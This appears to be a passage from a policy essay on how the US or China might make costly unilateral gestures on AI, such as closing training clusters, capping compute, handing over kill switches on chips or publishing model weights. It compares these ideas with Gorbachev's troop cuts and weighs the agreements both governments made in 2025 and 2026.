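Closing one well-known training site would be simpler to arrange and a smaller sacrifice. A cluster such as Horinger or Colossus 2 is such a small share of national compute that closing it would be weak evidence of the sender's aims unless further steps followed. But the closure would let both sides practise an inspection at low risk. It would work better as the first in a series of steps like Osgood's than as the subject of a grand announcement at the United Nations.

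### Stopping a training run or capping compute

Proposals to limit training are more common than proposals to destroy hardware. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* responds to an open letter in which AI company employees asked governments to "pace" frontier AI. It suggests first defining the point at which AI systems that do AI research would pose severe risks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would set fixed limits, banning new training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations and monitoring those above 10^22. It would also prohibit keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips together outside a monitored site.

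A rough calculation shows why the draft limits the number of chips as well as the size of training runs. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and perhaps 40% of that during training. Sixteen of them would need about five years to reach the banned amount of computation. Horinger's 81,000 H100-equivalents could reach it in about nine hours. A state that kept its chips and promised only to limit its training runs could therefore break that promise overnight, without building anything.

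The proposal that most resembles Gorbachev's speech comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project. The group's *AI 2040: Plan A* describes a verified agreement between the United States and China to slow AI development. In the interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), Kokotajlo says he now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that Chinese progress largely depends on American progress, so slowing American progress would also slow China's.

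If he is right, the United States could go first at much less risk. But if Chinese developers can keep advancing without learning from new American work, an American cap would give them time to catch up or take the lead. China could not use the same argument for going first, because it is behind.

### Disbanding an offensive unit

U.S. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that "dangerous" Chinese models were being used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If China disbanded a military team that used AI to break into foreign networks, it would give up a capability that an attacker would particularly want.

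But governments rarely publish the size of such hacking teams, so a rival would have no baseline, just as Washington had none in 1956. The hackers could move to another agency with their software, and the rival would have no visible equipment to count, such as tanks on a train.

Patell and Guest suggest changing the rules for secret programmes. The US defence secretary can currently restrict reports on the most sensitive weapons programmes to a few members of Congress. The Pentagon could give up this option for weapons developed with AI, or adopt a policy of never using them for a first strike. Either would make it harder for a president to act quietly, although Patell and Guest admit the announcement might alarm rivals by suggesting that such weapons were coming.

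### Chips under foreign control

Foreign monitors could watch some of a country's chips, or they could also have the power to disable them. Watching alone would show whether a state was keeping a promise but would not stop it from breaking one. A hostile state would give up much more if it knew it would lose the chips as soon as it attacked.

Patell and Guest propose keeping a large number of American chips in a country that Washington has little control over. American companies could still use the chips remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word. The chips could stay there indefinitely, so an aggressive American government could not wait to get them back before attacking. The United States might try to recover them by force, but it would have to strike the host and its main target at the same time.

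Plan A proposes something similar for new data centres. America might build its centres in Mongolia and China might build its centres in Canada, where the other side could destroy them without bombing its rival's homeland. Alternatively, each side could give its rival a kill switch for its new centres. Kokotajlo wants the compute added after the deal to be destroyed or disabled if the deal collapses, so that neither side can restart the race with far more chips than it had before.

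The critique *AI 2040* objects that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes before someone uses the switch, and asks whether the plan's supporters intend "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". A unilateral gesture also has this serious problem, because the sender would be giving its rival a new way to threaten it, perhaps over an unrelated quarrel about trade or Taiwan. Using a neutral host and depositing only a small share of chips would lower the danger but also make the deposit less persuasive.

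### Publishing model weights

Publishing a model's weights is the only one of these gestures that a state could never reverse. It is also the easiest to check, since anyone with enough chips could run the model. The nearest published proposal is Plan A's call for frontier training centres to reveal their designs, training methods and safety techniques while keeping customers' data private. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* supports this partly because researchers could then learn which practices were dangerous and stop using them.

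A leading state that published the weights of its best models would give up some of its lead, which a greedy state would want to keep. A state that was behind would lose much less, and might publish to undercut the leader's companies. Chinese developers already release the weights of many strong models for commercial reasons, so Washington would learn little about Beijing's aims from another release.

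A sender that published a model's weights would still have the model for its own use, and the rival could not know whether the sender had a better one in reserve. Criminals could use the weights too. A government worried about cyberattacks might see publication as closer to leaving weapons for anyone to take than to withdrawing tanks.

### What governments and companies did in 2025 and 2026

Several recent acts look at first like gestures of reassurance. For each one, the table gives a judgment of whether it was meant to reassure a rival and what the actor gave up.

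| Act | Meant to reassure a rival? | Cost to the sender |
|---|---|---|
| China told companies to stop buying Nvidia's AI chips, September 2025 | No | Slower access to compute |
| The United States eased controls on some chips, by May 2026 | Partly, as part of a trade bargain | Some of its lead in compute |
| China suspended controls on rare-earth exports until November 2026 | Partly, as part of the same bargain | Some bargaining power, which it could restore |
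| The two countries created an AI dialogue and an incident channel, May to September 2026 | Yes | Almost nothing |
| Anthropic kept its Claude Mythos model from the public, 2026 | No | Lost sales |
| The two presidents agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, November 2026 | Yes | Very little |

China's order on chips looks most like a sacrifice, but Washington had no reason to find it reassuring, because a greedy state would also want to free itself from a rival's suppliers. China's internet regulator told ByteDance, Alibaba and other companies to stop buying the chips and cancel existing orders (CSET 2025). In November 2026, Bessent attributed a shortage of Chinese orders for Nvidia's H200 chip to China's attempt to build its own chips.

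The American decision to allow H200 chip sales to China comes closest to a costly signal. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* (2026) lists it among the steps the two governments took to reduce tension. CNAS (2026), a Washington research institute, argues that every chip sold to China is one fewer for American companies and their allies and adds to the compute Beijing can use against American interests. An American government that wanted to dominate China would therefore have been reluctant to sell.

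However, the signal was weaker because Nvidia stood to profit from the sales and China eased its rare earth controls in return. The gesture was also limited. Bessent described the H200 as a second-tier chip and the best that China could buy with a licence.

Both sides gave up much less by agreeing to talk. The Standard's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance* (2026) reported in May that President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping had agreed to start a government dialogue on AI. In September they added a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Bessent said before the next summit that the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". But Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership,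 according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

The channel could still make a later gesture easier to understand. A government about to close a cluster could say in advance which chips it would remove and when, just as the Soviet commander in Hungary named the departing division. But both governments would have to send the right people. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) describes a May 2024 meeting in Geneva to which the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign-policy officials.

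In the latest exchange, in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump and Xi agreed, by Bessent's account, that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. This goes further than the 2024 agreement between Xi and President Joe Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But outsiders can't see whether a person or a machine made a decision inside a command centre. A hostile leader would also want to keep control of his own weapons, so he would give up little by making the promise.

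In the same week, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries. Bessent said the agreement on human control had "nothing to do with competition", but Beijing may see the two as linked. A paper from Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, cites America's stated aim of "winning the AI race" and its export controls among the causes of mutual suspicion. If China's main fear is that America is trying to win the race and hold it back, a promise about human commanders does not address it.

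Anthropic's decision to keep Claude Mythos private was costly but had a different audience from the Soviet cuts. The company said the model was too dangerous to release to the public, according to a news clip in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin* (2026). Withholding it may have protected people from misuse, but it gave Beijing no reason to feel safer, because an American company still had a powerful model.

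### Private owners

Gorbachev could order the Soviet army to withdraw its tanks. In the United States, private companies develop the leading models and own much of the computing power, so a president may not be able to give it up. CSET warned in 2023 that companies' interests could differ from those of their governments.

Patell and Guest reply that the American government can buy what companies develop and may become more closely involved with them. The Pentagon has already awarded contracts worth up to $200 million to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Rivals may also assume that companies and the government are more closely linked than they are. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat human champions at Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

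This explains why a rival would care about private chips, but it makes the sender's task harder. If Beijing treats companies as part of the American state, closing a public laboratory will not impress it while private clusters keep growing. Washington would need a law or a very expensive buyout. But a president who publicly overruled powerful companies would be taking the kind of political risk that Bowen thinks rivals find convincing.

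### Scarce chips and surplus tanks

The Soviet Union had far more tanks than NATO and could give up thousands while keeping enough for defence. No country has a comparable surplus of AI chips. CNAS argues that supply is so tight that the United States should put every chip to its most valuable use. Destroying working chips would also be a pure loss, whereas the Soviet cuts were expected to save money.

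The scarcity of modern chips makes a government less likely to destroy them, but it would also make the gesture easier to interpret. Sceptics in 1988 could attribute the Soviet cuts to a need for money, but nobody could plausibly say that a government had destroyed billions of dollars' worth of chips to balance its budget. However, scarcity increases the loss for every state, so it doesn't make the gesture any harder for a hostile state in particular.

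### Attack, defence and the speed of research

Tanks massed near a border looked like preparation for an attack, but a data centre looks much the same whatever its owner plans to do with it. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research institute, calls it a "category error" to treat AI as a class of weapons that governments can count and cap. It argues that AI is a general-purpose capability and that states compete over the chips, factories and talent behind it.

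The objection is strong against calling chips weapons, but weaker against using them for reassurance between governments. States also used tanks for defence, and NATO judged the threat from their numbers and position. The most useful AI counterpart to position may be what the chips are used for. Kokotajlo suggests a rule under which companies spend, say, 80% of their compute on serving customers and 20% on research. A country that moved compute from research to customers would be less able to surprise its rival with a sudden advance, much as a Soviet division with more infantry and fewer tanks was less able to break through. But a rival could check this only by monitoring working clusters, and the methods for doing so are less developed.

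Patell and Guest discuss "active shields", the engineer Eric Drexler's idea for weapons that could fire only in response to an attack. Such weapons would solve the problem if they worked, but nobody yet knows how to make a machine recognise aggression reliably or how to prove to a rival that the restriction is permanent.

### A year is a long time

Bush took a year to decide that Gorbachev was sincere, and NATO took 19 months to change its position. In his interview, Kokotajlo gave a median estimate that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. In November 2026 his group said that AI able to replace the best human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless governments or companies deliberately slowed down. A rival as cautious as Bush might not decide whether a gesture was sincere before such AI arrived.

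Waiting would also affect some gestures more than others. Suppose two countries start with equal stocks of chips, and that stocks grow by a factor of 2.5 a year. If one country destroys half its chips and then resumes building at the same rate, its rival keeps a two-to-one advantage. If the country instead freezes its stock at the present level, the rival's advantage grows:

| Months without a response | Rival's advantage if the sender destroys half its chips once | Rival's advantage if the sender freezes its stock |
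|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 to 1 | 1.0 to 1 |
| 6 | 2.0 to 1 | 1.6 to 1 |
| 12 | 2.0 to 1 | 2.5 to 1 |
| 19 | 2.0 to 1 | 4.3 to 1 |

About nine months after destroying half its chips, a country would have as many as before, and the rival might wonder what it had gained. Beyond that point, a freeze would leave the sender further behind than destroying the chips would. A unilateral freeze would therefore need an end date, or a rule that lets the sender start building again if the rival does not join in.

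Patell and Guest partly answer this by arguing that reassurance need not be complete. Bush, for example, proposed troop limits before he had made up his mind about Gorbachev. A rival that is unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible may need only a little more confidence to decide against a preventive attack, and that confidence needs to last only until the rival catches up or the danger passes in some other way. The timetable is a bigger problem for approaches in which repeated gestures slowly reduce suspicion, such as the one in the Toda Peace Institute's *Toward A 'Reassurance Spiral' in US-China Relations*.

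### Weakness or cover

Gorbachev worried that Americans would see his cuts as a forced retreat, and a pause in AI could be seen the same way. The National Institute for Public Policy argues that China is behind in leading models and hardware, and would gain by slowing everyone else while it tried to speed up. An official who believed this might see a Chinese pause as a sign of technical trouble or an attempt to trick Washington into stopping too. Alvin Wang Graylin, the guest on the Council on Foreign Relations podcast, rejects the usual American assumption that China would race ahead if the United States slowed down. The two views predict different responses to an American gesture, and neither government has made a gesture large enough to test them.

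A sender could look less weak by acting while its AI industry was visibly growing and by keeping the means to resume. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect states to sabotage any rival's aggressive bid for AI dominance, and think this would be relatively easy. If so, a country that gave up some chips could still stop a rival from exploiting the gesture, much as Osgood wanted the side that went first to keep its nuclear weapons. But a government that relied openly on sabotage would not seem very reassuring.

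The suspicion of hidden work is harder to answer. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports an estimate by Kokotajlo's group that inspectors and customer records could locate 98.5% of existing AI chips. If the missing 1.5% were spread evenly around the world, China would have about 40,000 untraced H100-equivalents, half the size of Horinger. But smuggled chips are the hardest to trace, so the missing chips may not be spread evenly. If they were all in China, it would have about 675,000, or a quarter of its estimated stock.

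Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026) adds that China could not secretly use 5 or 10% of the world's ordinary computers to make up the difference. That is probably true, but the tracing estimate assumes that both governments open their records and let inspectors in. A country making a unilateral gesture could open only its own records, and would have to do so before destroying anything.
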